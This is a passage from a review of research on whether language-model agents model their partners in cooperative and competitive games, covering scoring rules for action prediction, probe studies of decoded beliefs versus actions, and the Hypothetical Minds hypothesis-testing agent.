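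The lenient scoring rule also makes the agents' predictions look better than they were. It counts a prediction as correct if it matches either the partner's current action or its next one. The two agents make decisions at different times, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually in the middle of an action. Suppose the partner is carrying a cup to a table and will then put it down. An agent that sees the partner walking and predicts "go to the table" is scored as correct, even though it has only recognised what the partner is already doing.

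A strict rule, which accepts only the next action, cut accuracy for the type of action by more than a third on average. The best result fell from about 56% to about 35%. The problem was clearest in a further test in which both agents always knew where everything was. Seeing the partner then raised the larger Llama's lenient scores by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human, but did not raise its strict scores. Even with this knowledge, the two Llama models got the type of the next action wrong more than half the time. Having to predict still lowered success in all four comparisons, though by no more than 1.6 points for the larger model.

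How often an agent mentions its partner is no better a measure. Without the instruction to predict, the stronger models mentioned their partner more. The robot did so in 9.8% of its decisions with the small Llama and in 39.1% with DeepSeek, and the four models ranked in the same order for mentions as for success. Spontaneous mentions may therefore be a sign of a capable model. With the instruction, however, mentions rose to between 55% and 100% while success fell.

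The robot completed more than half of the subtasks in every run, yet it usually finished first and left the human working alone, a difference that team averages don't show. Szlatincsán and colleagues think this is because jobs only the human can do tend to come last, since a cup has to reach the sink before anyone can fill it. Seeing the partner and sharing locations saved time mainly by shortening the period when the human worked alone, and hardly changed who did what.

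### From observation to belief to action

A language model may fail to extract information about its partner from what it observes, fail to report that information when asked, or fail to act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these failures in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained linear probes to read the information from each model's activations as it chose an action, asked the model for the same information in words, and compared both with what it did.

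The experiments used three kinds of game. In repeated matrix games, the model faces an opponent that chooses between two actions with fixed but unknown probabilities. In a version of poker, it has to guess the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who is bluffing.

In four of five comparisons, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. Asking a model what it expects of a partner can therefore underestimate the information encoded in its network.

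The models' inferences about their opponents were also limited. When two types of opponent differed only in how often they chose each action, probes of the larger models identified the type correctly more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when the opponent's habits also depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue". The models also reacted less and less to new evidence. By the tenth round of the matrix games, the correlation between the changes in the decoded beliefs and those implied by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. Such an agent would be slow to notice a partner that changes its plan late in a task.

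The larger loss came from how the models acted on their beliefs. In about 95% of the matrix games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have covered nearly all of the rest. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

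Part of the reason is that Llama was biased toward the letter A. When A was the best response, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, it gave B a much lower probability. Listing B first did not help, because the bias was toward the letter rather than its position.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the beliefs affect actions by pushing the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, as in the probe experiments on simulated cars. In the matrix games, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss 20B stayed close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more but did not reliably earn them more points. This agrees with what Riemer and colleagues found when they supplied the partner's next move.

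The 95% figure needs careful interpretation because an opponent's strategy in the matrix games is little more than a count of its past choices. A simple linear predictor that saw only the game's history estimated the strategy almost as well as the probe did. The result shows that the model played worse than the available information allowed, but not that it formed a belief and then ignored it. The same predictor did no better than chance at identifying an opponent's type, so the network must have done some of that inference itself.

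These games are also not purely cooperative. In the main matrix games each player has its own payoffs, poker is competitive, and in The Chameleon most players are on the same side but must hide the word from one player. A teammate might also make up for a poor choice, which a fixed opponent never does. But agents can also fail to compute a best response when coordination is rewarded, as Riemer and colleagues saw in one such game.

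### Hypotheses tested before use

Some designs with explicit partner models do help. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent in which a language model writes down hypotheses about another agent's strategy, goal or skill. For each hypothesis, the model predicts what the other agent will do. A correct prediction earns the hypothesis r = 1 and a wrong one r = −1, and its value V changes by

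V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

Once V reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and plans around it until V falls below 0.7. Until a hypothesis reaches this threshold, the agent uses the newest one. When the model writes new hypotheses, it receives the best old ones and can refine them.

The threshold is hard to pass. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row, which raise its value to 0.76. One mistake then lowers the value to 0.23, and the hypothesis needs three more correct predictions to pass the threshold again. If a hypothesis is right with probability p, its value averages 2p − 1 over a long run, so it has to be right 85% of the time to average 0.7.

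Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four games with 30 kinds of partners and opponents. In the cooperative game, the cooks work in a kitchen divided in two, and each side is closer to some of the things they need. With GPT-4 as its language model, the agent outscored every rival, including two reinforcement-learning methods and three other language-model designs, in every version of this game. Its lead was clearest when the partner was competent. With a partner that did nothing useful, the other language-model agents did relatively well, because the task was then to repeat a fixed sequence of steps alone. This is what one would expect if the agent's advantage comes from adapting to its partner.

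One of those rivals, PlanReAct, differs only in that it plans without the partner module, so the comparison is a fair test of the module as a whole. The evidence about its parts comes from a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors, where testing and refining hypotheses improved the results. The agent earned roughly nothing until it validated a hypothesis, after which it won consistently. Nobody tested the parts separately in the kitchen, and the averages come from five episodes per setting. With the same design, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B.

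A third study, *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), found mixed results. Three agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a small city, with or without a step in which each wrote down what it expected the others to do. Kostka and Chudziak report that stronger models sometimes coordinated better with this step, while weaker ones often predicted wrongly and got in each other's way. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models, got its best score when this step was the only addition. The agents also announced their plans to each other, which left less to predict.

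### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference is whether predictions are checked before the agent relies on them. Cross and colleagues' agent continues to trust a hypothesis only if it keeps being right. The household agents acted on each prediction at once, and under the strict rule even the best of them named the right type of action only about a third of the time. Hardly any of those predictions would have passed a test with an 85% threshold. Other designs that have worked also do the comparison between predictions and behaviour outside the language model. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent follows whichever predictor has made the fewest mistakes, and Goel and colleagues use Bayes' rule for the tracking and a fixed test to decide when the agent should replan.

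An agent can test a hypothesis about its partner only if the thing it describes lasts long enough. A strategy or a level of skill stays the same for many rounds, so early mistakes do little harm and a correct hypothesis remains useful. In a household task, each of the partner's actions is over as soon as it happens, and an agent that has just seen its partner pick up a cup still knows little about which object the partner will want next.

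The partners also differed, as Cross and colleagues' agent worked with ready-made bots that were not trying to predict it. In the household study, both agents ran on the same model and had the same instruction, so each could leave the plate for the other to handle. Predicting caused a similar problem in Yuan and colleagues' tasks, where identical agents that guessed each other's choice often failed to meet at the same target.

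Computation may explain some of the gap. The partner module in Hypothetical Minds calls the language model eight times while it is looking for a good hypothesis, and twice afterwards. The household agents had 250 tokens for everything. PlanReAct had no comparable extra computation, so part of the improvement over PlanReAct could come from extra reasoning, whether or not it was about partners.

The difference in scoring between the kitchen and household tasks matters less than it might seem. Missing one soup lowers a kitchen score slightly, whereas one misplaced plate fails the whole household task. But the household agents also completed a smaller part of their tasks when they had to predict, in the same 15 of 16 comparisons.

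### Stronger models

Most of the models in these studies are old or small. Sobotka and colleagues also tested the later models GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but without probes, because their developers do not give access to the activations. In matrix games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap between belief and action. Responding optimally to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%.

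GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Their beliefs still drifted away from Bayes' rule over time, but more slowly. Claude's written reasoning often included an estimate of what the opponent would do. Here, stating a belief about another player seems to go with better play, the opposite of what happened in the household. The difference may be that these models could work out a response before answering, and that the opponent's habits did not change.

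None of these studies tested the more capable models that now exist. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the kitchen programs in Chirra and colleagues' experiments, but they did so in advance and didn't play the game, so the results don't show whether a model would act on its predictions while playing.
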